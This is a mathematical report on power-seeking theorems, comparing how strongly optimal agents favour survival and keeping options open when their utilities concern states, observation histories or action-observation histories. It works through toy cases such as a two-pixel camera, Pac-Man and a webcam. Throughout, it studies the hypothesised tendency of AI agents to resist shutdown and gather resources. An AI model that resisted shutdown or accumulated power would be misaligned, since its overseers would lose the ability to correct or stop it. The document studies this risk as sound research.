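# Power-seeking theorems for utilities over observation and action histories

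## Histories, states and the question at issue

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which choices suit most goals. They identify conditions under which more goals favour staying in operation, or keeping several courses of action open, than favour the reverse. The theorems make precise an older informal idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 of aims that help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". For example, a machine that fetches coffee and a machine that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both have reason to avoid destruction because it would end their work. Much of the interest in the subject comes from research on artificial intelligence, where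 some researchers worry that a capable system might resist shutdown or gather resources whatever its designers had asked for.

The strength of agents' tendency to seek power depends on what their goals are about. For ideal agents with arbitrary goals, the tendency is moderate when the goals concern the situations they pass through, and extremely strong when the goals concern the whole sequence of their observations. In the standard deterministic setting, these agents have no such tendency when their goals concern the whole sequence of their actions and observations.

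### Agents, environments and policies

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. In the set-up of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), at each discrete time step the agent sends the environment one action from a finite set and receives one observation from another finite set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot, whose actions move motors or send data packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. In this report, an episode ends after a fixed number of steps T, called the time horizon. A deterministic environment always returns the same observations for the same sequence of actions. In a stochastic environment, the actions and observations so far determine only the probability of each possible next observation.

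A state is a description of the environment at one moment that is complete enough that nothing else about the past affects what comes next. Observations may reveal the state fully or only in part. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, the standard model for the fully observed case. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives a probability distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. Some states are terminal, which means that every action leads back to the same state. Turner and colleagues use terminal states to represent shutdown.

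Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study agents meant to succeed across a vast array of environments, so they do not assume that the present state screens off the past. They work instead with the history, the full record of the agent's exchange with its environment so far. A policy takes any history and returns a probability distribution over the next action. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. In a Markov decision process, a policy can depend on the current state alone, since that state already contains all that matters for the future.

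A utility function represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to every outcome. A policy and a stochastic environment together produce a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. The lottery's expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, stresses that maximising expected utility in this sense is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility concerns how it pursues its goals, but he still calls it substantive.

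In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical feedback, the utility usually takes a narrower form. Each step yields a reward, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. The agent therefore gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step when γ is close to 0, and long-run rewards matter most as γ approaches 1.

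In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent can choose action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives 2 but each time ends the interaction with probability one half, before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 gives a return of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always choosing action 2 gives a lower expected return of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. But if action 2 gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, its expected return would rise to 4/3, and always choosing it would be the better policy. Expected utility does not in itself favour staying alive, so if survival has an advantage across many goals, that advantage must come from the way the options are laid out.

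### The two-pixel camera

A toy environment, small enough to list in full, suffices for most of the argument. An agent sees a camera image with two pixels, each either 0 or 1. The image starts at 00, and the episode lasts three steps. At each step the agent chooses to flip pixel 1 or pixel 2, then observes the resulting image. If it chooses pixel 1 at the first step, the image changes to 10 and freezes. The agent can still choose actions, but they no longer affect what it observes, so the freeze is the equivalent of death. If the agent chooses pixel 2 first, both actions keep working until the end of the episode.

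The environment is deterministic, so each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of images. An observation history is the full sequence of what the agent observes over an episode, without its actions. Leaving out the initial 00, which is always the same, the agent can bring about five of them:

| Actions (pixel flipped at steps 1, 2, 3) | Observation history | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then anything | 10, 10, 10 | frozen |
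| 2, 1, 1 | 01, 11, 01 | working |
| 2, 1, 2 | 01, 11, 10 | working |
| 2, 2, 1 | 01, 00, 10 | working |
| 2, 2, 2 | 01, 00, 01 | working |

No choice of actions produces any other triple of images, such as 11, 11, 11. The reachable histories are those the agent can still bring about. There are five before the first step. Flipping pixel 1 leaves one, and flipping pixel 2 leaves four.

The camera also shows that an observation may not determine the state. Suppose the image is 10 after three steps. The camera may be frozen or working, and the last image alone does not settle which. A full description of the state has to include whether the camera is frozen, along with the image and the number of steps left. An agent that remembers the earlier images can tell, because the first image was 10 if the camera is frozen and 01 if it is working.

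### Three things to attach a utility to

A state-based objective assigns a reward R to each state and computes the value of an episode from those rewards. For three steps with discounting, the value is R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃), where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states after each action. A utility over observation histories instead assigns a number directly to each complete sequence o₁, o₂, o₃. A utility over action-observation histories assigns one to each complete sequence a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃. This last class is the broadest, and the literature on general agents has long allowed for it. *Model-based Utility Functions* defines utility on interaction histories, with values between 0 and 1, and Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI, a theoretical model of a general reinforcement learner, from sums of rewards to utilities of this kind.

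The histories 01, 11, 01 and 01, 00, 01 differ only in the middle image and end in the same state. An objective that depends only on the final state must assign them equal value, whereas a utility over observation histories may assign 1 to one of them and 0 to the other.

Rewards at the intermediate steps make it possible to express more goals, but not all of them. For example, no assignment of rewards to the camera's states can express the goal "finish on 01 if the middle image was 11, and finish on 10 if it was 00". Two histories satisfy this goal (01, 11, 01 and 01, 00, 10) and two violate it (01, 11, 10 and 01, 00, 01). Both pairs contain the same rewards with the same discount weights, so their total values are equal, but expressing the goal requires the first pair to have the larger total. A designer could get round this by enlarging the state to include a record of its own past, but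 the states would then effectively be histories.

Recording actions as well as observations distinguishes more histories. Suppose the agent flips pixel 1 and then, with the camera already frozen, chooses pixel 1 twice more in one episode and pixel 2 twice in another. Both episodes show 10, 10, 10, so every utility over observation histories assigns them the same value. A utility over action-observation histories can rank either one higher. For example, a utility that rewards choosing pixel 2 as often as possible, regardless of the images, ranks the second episode higher. While the camera works, the change from one image to the next shows which pixel the agent flipped, so recording the actions adds information only once the camera freezes.

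In the camera example, then, the three domains run from coarse to fine. This ordering can fail when an environment hides part of its state. A reward can then depend on a fact that no observation reveals, and a utility over observation histories cannot represent that reward.

### How the results developed

The formal work began with narrower assumptions, in a 2016 theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares about agents that allocate resources across the regions of a divided environment. Tarsney objects that results that depend on so many assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Turner and colleagues proved, without modelling resources explicitly, that certain symmetries in a Markov decision process are enough to make keeping options available optimal for most reward functions over states. For an agent that maximises its long-run average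 reward, the same kind of symmetry favours heading towards larger sets of terminal states. Their results covered optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments and left partial observability to future work.

In 2021 Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, extended the argument to histories. This was easier than he had expected because the proofs did not depend on Markov decision processes. They need a finite set of lotteries over outcomes, a real-valued utility for each outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility, and the outcomes can be either states or histories. The tendency to seek power was far stronger for utilities over observation histories than for utilities over states, and it disappeared for utilities over action-observation histories. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then relaxed the assumption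 that the agent is optimal. The decision procedure need only be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An outcome in that paper can be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory, or the receipt of a physical item.

### What "most goals" ranges over

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and "most" has no meaning until we specify what the goals are defined on. Tarsney fixes a finite set of at least three outcomes and draws a utility function at random, from a distribution under which swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. He also requires that the distribution rule out no region of possible utilities and give probability zero to an agent being indifferent between all outcomes. An intermediate aim is weakly convergent if an agent with this utility function is at least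 as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The grades matter because arguments for catastrophic risk rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal defence nor the theorems establish it in a form strong enough to support those arguments.

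All of these definitions depend on the set of outcomes, which is a modelling choice. In the camera example, the frozen branch is a single outcome if outcomes are observation histories, but several if they are action-observation histories. Anyone who says what "most goals" favour in this example has chosen one of these descriptions, perhaps without realising it.

Once the outcomes are fixed, one must still decide how to weigh the goals defined on them. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a fork. If the only reward lies down one path, taking that path is always optimal, so the probability that going left is optimal seems to depend entirely on prior beliefs about where the reward is. They instead take any utility function and count how many rearrangements of its values favour each choice. They acknowledge that this count treats all rearrangements equally, although designers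 may be more likely to specify some than others.

Tarsney leaves to other work the question of what happens when agents care about their own actions. He guesses that, given our ignorance, an intrinsic dislike of seeking power is no more likely than an intrinsic liking for it, so such agents might still tend to seek power on balance. This guess is reasonable for an agent that has some preferences about its actions alongside ordinary goals about the world. It fails for arbitrary utilities over complete action-observation histories, where the tendency disappears in the standard case.

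His argument about survival depends on how outcomes are described. He says that a destroyed agent has one lottery available and that a surviving agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival can only add to what the agent can bring about. He grants that this takes some idealisation. In the camera example, the argument works if outcomes are final images, because death leads to 10 and a working camera can finish on 10 or 01. It fails if outcomes are histories. An agent that flips pixel 2 first has already seen 01 and can never produce the history 10, 10, 10. The options after survival then no longer include the option after death, so any comparison between them has to pair the frozen history with different histories.

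## Counting the rearrangements of a utility function

A surviving agent in the two-pixel camera cannot reproduce the frozen history, so the argument for survival must rest on comparing goals. Turner and colleagues start with a utility function that makes death the best choice, then swap the value of the outcome that follows death with the value of an outcome that only a survivor can reach. The resulting utility function has the same values in different places and makes survival the best choice. The more swaps of this kind an environment allows, the more the rearrangements that favour survival outnumber those that favour death.

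### Three outcomes and six variants

Turner and Tadepalli introduce the count with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They reduce the game to three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or at an apple. Suppose the agent's utility function assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, so that the agent goes left. There are six ways to distribute these three values:

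| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Each row is a variant of the original utility function, with the same values rearranged among the outcomes. The orbit of a utility function is the set of all its variants, including the function itself. In this orbit, two variants favour death and four favour survival, because each outcome has the top value in two rows and the agent survives in two of the three outcomes. Only the order of the values matters, so the values 3, 2 and 1 would give the same result.

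Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit, and starting from any of the six rows produces the same table. A result that holds in every orbit therefore covers all utility functions, without requiring a probability for each. Turner and Tadepalli use orbits to define "most". Given two sets of options, A and B, most variants favour B with strength n if, in every orbit, at least n times as many variants strictly favour B as strictly favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Turner and colleagues had used the case n = 1, and compared it to an election in which each variant has one vote and the larger set of options cannot lose.

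### When one set of options contains copies of another

The table has a pattern that carries over to larger cases. Exchanging the values of death and the cherry turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Exchanging the values of death and the apple turns the first row into the last and the second into the fifth. Together, the exchanges turn the two rows that favour death into all four that favour survival, reaching each of the four exactly once.

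Such a swap is an involution, a permutation that undoes itself when applied a second time. An involution can swap several pairs of outcomes at once. Involutions act on lotteries as well as utility functions. If we swap the labels "death" and "cherry", a coin toss between the cherry and the apple becomes a coin toss between death and the apple.

B contains a copy of A if some involution turns A into a subset of B. For n copies, Turner and Tadepalli require n involutions, φ₁ to φₙ. Each φᵢ must turn A into a subset Bᵢ of B and map every other copy Bⱼ onto itself. The second requirement prevents counting the same copy twice. In the Pac-Man example, A contains death and B contains the cherry and the apple, so B contains two copies of A.

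Copies can be more complex than single outcomes. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent in one part of an environment can stay in a state for ever or alternate between it and a neighbouring state. Another part has its own pair of states, where the agent has the same two options and can also move to the neighbour and stay there. Swapping the labels of the two pairs turns the two options in the first part into two of the three in the second, so the second part contains a copy of the first.

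When A is a subset of B, the definition implies that B contains any number of copies of A, because the permutation that changes nothing is an involution. Turner and Tadepalli note this and allow it because it does no harm. If every option in A is also in B, no utility function can strictly favour A, so the number of rearrangements that strictly favour A is zero, and so is n times that number. Tarsney's argument that a survivor can always imitate a dead agent describes a case of this kind.

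The theorem also requires each involution to map the whole menu, C, onto itself. C contains every lottery the agent can choose, including any outside A and B. To see why this condition is needed, suppose an agent can choose a cherry, an apple, or a coin toss between an apple and a pear. Let A contain the cherry and B the apple. Swapping the two labels turns A into B, so B contains a copy of A. But it also turns the coin toss into one between a cherry and a pear, which is not on the menu. Now give the three fruits the values 10, 6 and 0 in all six ways. The cherry is the best choice in three variants, the apple in two, and the coin toss in one. B is best in fewer variants than A, although it contains a copy of A, because the coin toss can yield an apple but not a cherry. With the values 10, 1 and 0, each option is best in two variants. So when the menu includes lotteries, the sizes of the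 values can matter as well as their order.

### Why at least n/(n+1) of the variants agree

Suppose that B contains n copies of A and that each involution φᵢ maps the menu onto itself. Let u be any utility function that strictly favours A, meaning that the best lottery on the menu is in A and no lottery in B is equally good. Let φᵢ·u be the variant of u that φᵢ produces.

If we relabel the lotteries and the utility function together, every expected utility stays the same, since each probability still multiplies the same value. The lotteries in Bᵢ therefore have the same expected utilities under φᵢ·u as the lotteries in A had under u. Because φᵢ only shuffles the menu, the menu's collection of expected utilities is unchanged, so the best lottery is now in Bᵢ. And because φᵢ is its own inverse, the lotteries in A now have the expected utilities that those in Bᵢ had before, all of which were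 below the maximum. So φᵢ·u strictly favours B. Each utility function that favours A therefore has n variants that favour B.

It remains to show that these variants are all different. A single involution φᵢ cannot send two utility functions to the same variant, because applying φᵢ again recovers the original function. Suppose instead that two distinct involutions, φᵢ and φⱼ, send u and u′, which both favour A, to the same variant v. Since φᵢ produces v from u, some lottery in Bᵢ is the best on the menu under v. But φⱼ produces v from u′ and maps Bᵢ onto itself, so the lotteries in Bᵢ have the same expected utilities under v as under u′, perhaps in a different order. None of them was the best under u′, so none is the best under v. This is a contradiction, so no variant arises twice.

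If k variants in an orbit strictly favour A, then at least nk strictly favour B. So at least n/(n+1) of the variants that strictly favour one set over the other favour B. In the remaining variants, either both sets contain a best option or neither does. Counting these together with the variants that favour B can only raise the share, so at least n/(n+1) of all variants in the orbit weakly favour B, meaning that they do not strictly favour A.

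Turner and colleagues had proved only the case n = 1, where the bound is one half. They asked whether a million suitable involutions would ensure a stronger tendency than a single one, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. One environment in the earlier paper has four states where an agent can stay forever, one of which represents shutdown. The earlier result showed that, for an agent that maximises its average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the variants of any reward function. The later result raised that bound to three quarters.

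### Outcomes need not be states

The proof does not involve states, rewards or time, so it also applies to histories. Turner and Tadepalli write the utility function as a vector u with one entry for each of the d outcomes, and a lottery as a vector x of the outcomes' probabilities. The expected utility is x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d, and permuting the outcomes means reordering the entries.

The original theorems fit this form if the outcomes are states. For each policy, Turner and colleagues record how often the agent can expect to visit each state, discounting later visits. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a lottery over states. This lottery usually spreads over several states, which makes copies hard to find because one relabelling has to match whole patterns of visits.

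If the outcomes are observation histories, the vector has one entry for every conceivable history. The two-pixel camera can show four images at each of three steps, so there are 4³ = 64 histories. The agent can reach only five of them, but its utility function assigns values to all 64, and a permutation can move a value from an unreachable history to a reachable one. The environment is deterministic, so each deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single history. A contains the frozen history, and B contains the four histories in which the camera keeps working. For each history in B, an involution swaps it with the frozen history and leaves the other 62 unchanged. All four involutions map the set of five reachable histories onto itself. So n is 4, and at least four fifths of the variants of any utility function over observation histories weakly favour flipping pixel 2 first.

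Matching is easy here because a relabelling can swap any certain outcome with any other. When chance affects what the agent observes, the lotteries on the two sides may have different probabilities, and then there may be no relabelling that matches them.

### The exact fraction

When every option is a certain outcome, we can replace the bound with an exact count. Suppose one choice leaves *a* outcomes reachable and the other leaves *b*, with no overlap, and that no two outcomes have the same value. Each variant of the utility function then has a single best reachable outcome. For any two reachable outcomes *x* and *y*, swapping their values pairs each variant in which *x* is best with one in which *y* is best. Each of the *a* + *b* reachable outcomes is therefore best in the same number of variants, so the second choice is optimal in *b*/(*a* + *b*) of them. This fraction is two thirds for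 Pac-Man and four fifths for the camera. Unreachable outcomes increase the size of the orbit (the camera's has 64! members, about 10⁸⁹) but don't change the fraction.

The bound equals the exact fraction whenever b is a multiple of a. Otherwise it is too low, because it counts only whole copies. With two outcomes on one side and three on the other, the larger side contains one whole copy of the smaller, so the bound is one half, while the exact fraction is three fifths. Turner and Tadepalli accept this loss when they analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple of many rooms. The agent's reward depends only on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Here n is the number of possible screens at that step that require having left the first room, divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Leaving the room makes far more combinations of rooms, items and points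 possible, so n is large and the rounding has little effect on the bound.

They also conjectured a fractional law that would not discard the remainder. Suppose A splits into m parts, and B contains n copies of each part, through involutions that leave the other parts in place. The conjecture is that at least n/m times as many variants favour B as favour A. If A has two certain outcomes and B has three, this would give a ratio of 3/2, which matches the exact count above.

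When outcomes are certain, the law also holds for tied values, provided b is at least a. Suppose k of the reachable outcomes share the highest value. A variant strictly favours the first choice only if all k are on the first side. There are "a choose k" ways to place them there, and "b choose k" ways to place them on the second side. If k is no larger than a, the second number is at least b/a times the first. If k is larger than a, no variant strictly favours the first choice. The hard part of the conjecture is therefore genuine lotteries, where a best option need not correspond to a single best outcome.

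### Ties

The bound holds for every utility function only because of the word "weakly", which can cover many cases of indifference. Take a utility function over the camera's histories that assigns 1 to a single history and 0 to the other 63. Exchanging two zeros changes nothing, so many permutations produce the same variant, and the orbit has just 64 members, one for each history that could be assigned the 1. In four of them, the 1 is on a history that requires survival, so they strictly favour survival. In one, it is on the frozen history, so that member strictly favours death. In the other 59, it is on a history the agent cannot reach, so every option is worth 0 and the agent is indifferent.

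The theorem holds in this orbit, since 63 of the 64 variants weakly favour survival, far more than four fifths. But 60 of the 64 also weakly favour death, which is more than four fifths too, so the weak fraction alone does not show that survival has any advantage. The strict preferences do show one, because four variants strictly favour survival and one strictly favours death, exactly the ratio that n = 4 requires.

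Other goals have fewer ties. Suppose half of the 64 histories satisfy a goal and the other half do not, with values of 1 and 0. The three cases compare as follows:

| Utility function over the 64 histories | Variants strictly for survival | Variants strictly for death | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one history, 0 on 63 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 92.2% |
| 1 on 32 histories, 0 on 32 | 47.4% | 3.0% | 49.6% |
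| 64 different values | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In the middle row, the variants that strictly favour survival outnumber those that strictly favour death by almost 16 to 1, a much higher ratio than in the last row, but they make up less than half of the orbit. An agent with four histories to choose from will usually find one that satisfies the goal, so death is seldom strictly better. However, the frozen history satisfies the goal in half of the variants, and survival is not strictly better in those.

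How much this matters depends on how common ties are. Utility functions with ties take up no volume in the 64-dimensional space of utility functions over the camera's histories, so an agent whose values were drawn independently between 0 and 1 would, with probability 1, have no ties. But many of the goals people state, such as winning a game or passing a test, have only two values, so many histories tie. For these goals, "at least four fifths weakly favour survival" does not mean "at least four fifths favour survival".

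When an agent is indifferent, the count depends on how it breaks ties. One rule Turner and Tadepalli consider is to choose uniformly at random among all the best lotteries. In the 59 indifferent variants above, an agent that follows this rule picks each of the five reachable histories with probability 1/5, so it survives with probability 4/5. Survival is then the likelier choice in 63 of the 64 variants. An agent that instead chooses between the two first moves with equal probability survives half the time in those 59 variants. If a designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for the frozen history to every variant, all 59 ties become strict preferences for death, and the agent prefers death in 60 variants and survival in 4. The permutations do not move this bonus, so the theorem does not cover the resulting set of utility functions.

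Impatience can also lead an agent to choose the route that keeps fewer options open. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north eventually gives access to every long-run option that going north-east does, and to one more. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward never does worse by going north. But north is the longer way to the options that both routes share, so an agent that is even slightly impatient prefers to reach those by going north-east. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a discount rate approaching 1, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3. Going north still gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3) by their measure, which averages the best obtainable reward across reward functions.

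The extreme case is a utility function that assigns 0 to everything. No permutation changes it, so its orbit has one member, and an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between all its options. This can matter for trained agents, because they may have a default behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli observe that learned policies in Montezuma's Revenge tend to stay in the first room when there is no reward signal. Permuting the all-zero function cannot change this behaviour, so Turner and Tadepalli exclude the function from that part of their analysis.

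### From counts to probabilities

An orbit count compares numbers of utility functions, and turning it into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each function is. Tarsney assumes what he calls symmetry, that swapping utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged. He argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no grounds for treating one outcome differently from another. Symmetry makes all variants within an orbit equally likely, so averaging over the orbits turns the counts into probabilities. B is then at least n times as likely as A to be strictly favoured, and the probability that B is weakly favoured is at least n/(n+1).

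One symmetric distribution gives each of the camera's 64 histories an independent value drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and the agent prefers survival with probability exactly 4/5. A symmetric distribution need not be uniform, and the values need not be independent. For example, choosing one history at random and assigning it 1, with 0 for the rest, is also symmetric, but the probability of a strict preference for survival is then only 1/16.

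Without symmetry, an orbit count is compatible with almost any probability. Suppose we are 90% certain that an agent in the camera environment values the frozen history above all others. At least four fifths of the variants of its utility function still weakly favour survival, but the agent will choose death with at least 90% probability. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when we know precisely which reward function the agent has. They are right, but then the count describes the function's other variants and does not help predict what the agent will do.

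They also permute beliefs about rewards, just as they permute the rewards themselves. A permutation can turn a belief that the reward is probably in one state into a belief that it is probably in another, and the orbit of a belief contains all the versions produced this way. If a belief treats the rewards of all states as independent draws from the same distribution, permuting it changes nothing, so its orbit has only one member. For such a belief, the claim about most variants reduces to a direct comparison of two probabilities.

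Whether real goals resemble typical members of their orbits is an empirical question. Turner and colleagues say that, with no prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that variants which avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. One could also weight variants by their simplicity instead of counting them equally.

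Turner and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind within an orbit hold only in pairs. Most variants can prefer one option to a second, and most can prefer the second to a third, without most ranking all three in that order, because the two majorities can consist of different variants. Suppose an agent can choose between three doors, which offer one, two and three outcomes respectively. It can obtain any of these outcomes with certainty, and all six have different utilities. Three fifths of the variants prefer the third door to the second, and two thirds prefer the second to the first. But only a third rank the doors in the order third, second, first, because the third door holds the best outcome in half of the variants, and the second door holds a better outcome than the first in two thirds of those.

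A count also ignores the strength of preferences. A variant that assigns survival only slightly more utility counts as much as one under which an agent would give up almost anything to survive. This matters for Thorstad's objection. He distinguishes the claim that certain means would help to achieve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue those means, and he adds that arguments for catastrophe need a further claim about how far the agents would go. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Part of this objection can be answered for the ideal agents in these theorems, because a utility function over complete outcomes already includes such scruples, as low values for the outcomes that violate them. But an agent with scruples has a particular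 pattern of values, and most permutations of its utility function would destroy that pattern. What is optimal for most of the functions in its orbit is therefore weak evidence about what the agent would do.

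## Utilities over what the agent observes

Survival has a smaller advantage when goals concern the last image than when they concern the whole sequence of images, because it leaves fewer possible last images than possible sequences. In the two-pixel camera, an agent that flips pixel 2 first can still produce four sequences, but these end on only two different images. Longer episodes widen the difference, because the number of sequences grows with every step, while the number of possible last images eventually stops growing.

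### Rewards attached to states

Turner and colleagues proved one result that holds at every discount rate from 0 to 1, and another that applies much more widely, but to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. The first result compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state. Suppose that the discounted records of state visits possible after a contain a copy of those possible after a′, and that the agent has no other way to get from its present state to the states that follow these two actions. Then, in the orbit of any reward function, at least as many variants make a optimal and a′ not optimal as do the reverse.

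The two-pixel camera meets these conditions. Its states include the step number, so after death the agent passes through three different frozen states in a fixed order. If we swap their labels with those of the three states along one surviving route, such as 01, 11, 01, the record for death becomes one of the records for survival. The two records then match at every step, and therefore at any discount rate, so at least half of the variants of any reward function weakly favour flipping pixel 2.

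The theorem with n copies does not improve on one half here. It requires several relabellings, each of which leaves the other copies in place, but all four surviving routes begin with the same state, a working camera that shows 01, so any relabelling that moves the frozen route onto one of them also disturbs the other three.

In larger environments, even one relabelling that matches whole patterns of visits can be hard to find. Most of this difficulty disappears if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, because the states it passes through early on don't affect that average. Only the share of time it eventually spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues compare sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of another, and the remaining patterns involve none of the same states, then ending up in the first set is optimal for at least as many variants as ending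 up in the second.

The condition on the remaining patterns leaves out any pattern that is never the single best choice. For example, an agent that can stay forever in either of two states never does better by alternating between them, because the average of two rewards cannot exceed the larger one. Turner and colleagues expect many environments to have the symmetries their results require, since repeated parts are common. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three matching sets, one for each room.

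Matching is easiest for states in which the agent can stay forever. An agent that stays in one state spends all its time there in the long run, and swapping the labels of two such states turns one long-run pattern into the other. So if an agent can settle in several different states, then for any one of them, ending up elsewhere is optimal for at least half of the variants. A robot that can idle in the centre of a room therefore tends not to stay on that spot, though it may still cross it. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid entering that state at all. This is why the theorem implies a tendency to avoid shutdown.

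Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. They treat each "game over" screen as a terminal state that shows the final position of everything in the maze. A player who escapes the nearest ghost can reach thousands of other long-run patterns, including later deaths in other positions. The theorem therefore implies a tendency to avoid dying immediately, whatever rewards the screens carry, but not a tendency to live as long as possible.

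These results do not automatically extend to an agent that discounts the future slightly. Turner and colleagues proved that their measure of power changes continuously as the discount rate approaches 1, so an action that gives strictly more power at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. They left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work, and their example of the longer northern route shows that slight discounting can change which route is optimal. They conjecture that at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents.

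At a discount rate of 0, the agent maximizes only the reward for its next state. The camera's next state is either a frozen 10 or a working 01, and if no two rewards are equal, each has the higher reward in exactly half of the variants. The tendency to survive disappears because the agent gives no weight to the later steps, where its extra options would matter.

Thorstad describes how people use this theorem to argue that many artificial agents will resist orders to shut down, if most reward functions favour keeping options open and shutdown is an extreme way of closing them. Shutdown is more extreme the more options the agent would lose, and it would usually lose far more when its goals concern whole sequences of observations.

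### A webcam with ten thousand pixels

In 2021, Alexander Turner extended the argument to histories using a larger version of the camera. The agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. As in the small camera, the agent dies if it flips pixel 1 first and keeps control of the image until the end if it flips pixel 2 first.

Only one observation history is possible after death. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 49 choices left, each with 10,000 options. Different choices produce different sequences of images, because each image differs from the previous one only in the pixel the agent flipped. So 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, histories are still reachable. Each counts as a copy of the frozen history, as in the small camera, so at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the variants of any utility function over observation histories weakly favour flipping pixel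 2 over flipping pixel 1.

If no two histories have the same utility, this is also the exact fraction, so death is better in only about one variant in 10¹⁹⁶. The comparison leaves out the other 9,998 pixels the agent could flip first, each of which leaves another 10¹⁹⁶ histories reachable. When all first moves are compared, death is the best choice in about one variant in 10²⁰⁰.

Ties make these numbers less informative for simple goals. If half of all conceivable histories satisfy a goal, survival is strictly better in only about half of the variants. In the rest, the frozen history satisfies the goal, so survival can only tie with death. The split would be about the same if survival left a thousand histories reachable instead of 10¹⁹⁶. For such goals, the huge number measures only how rarely death is strictly better.

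The theorem also applies when neither choice kills the agent. In Turner's second case, the first choice leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels for the rest of the episode, so it can still produce 2⁴⁹ histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Each copy must contain all of these, so the number of copies that fit among the histories available with full control is 10¹⁹⁶ divided by 5.6 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹. Turner's figure of 10¹⁸² is more than five times too large because he rounded 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ before dividing. With the corrected number, the fraction of variants that weakly favour full control is still almost exactly 1.

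Milder restrictions have much less effect. If the first choice disables half of the pixels, the agent keeps 5,000⁴⁹ histories, and full control leaves 2⁴⁹ times as many. If it disables a single pixel, full control leaves only (10,000/9,999)⁴⁹, or about 1.005, times as many, and is better in 50.1% of the variants without ties. The ratio becomes enormous when the agent loses a large share of its options at each of the 49 remaining steps.

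### Sequences and last images

To compare histories with states, Turner modelled a smaller webcam, with 2 by 2 pixels, as a Markov decision process. The episode still lasts 50 steps. Each state includes the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive. After the episode ends, the agent stays in its last state forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for that state, regardless of the earlier images.

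If the agent dies, it can reach one terminal state. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can reach eight, one for each possible last image. The agent has to flip exactly one of the four pixels at each step, which changes the number of 1s from even to odd or from odd to even. After 50 flips from an image of four 0s, the number of 1s must be even. One image has no 1s, six have two and one has four. At least 8/9 of the variants of any reward function therefore weakly favour survival. Turner counted all 16 images of four pixels and gave a bound of 16/17, which would be correct if the agent also had an action that left the image unchanged.

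This correction does not affect his main point. The same agent can produce 4⁴⁹ observation histories, about 3.2 × 10²⁹, after flipping pixel 2. If no two outcomes have equal value, death is better in one variant in nine when the outcomes are last states, and in about one variant in 3 × 10²⁹ when they are histories. On average, about 4 × 10²⁸ of the surviving histories end on each reachable image, and an objective that depends only on the last state gives the same value to every history that ends on the same image.

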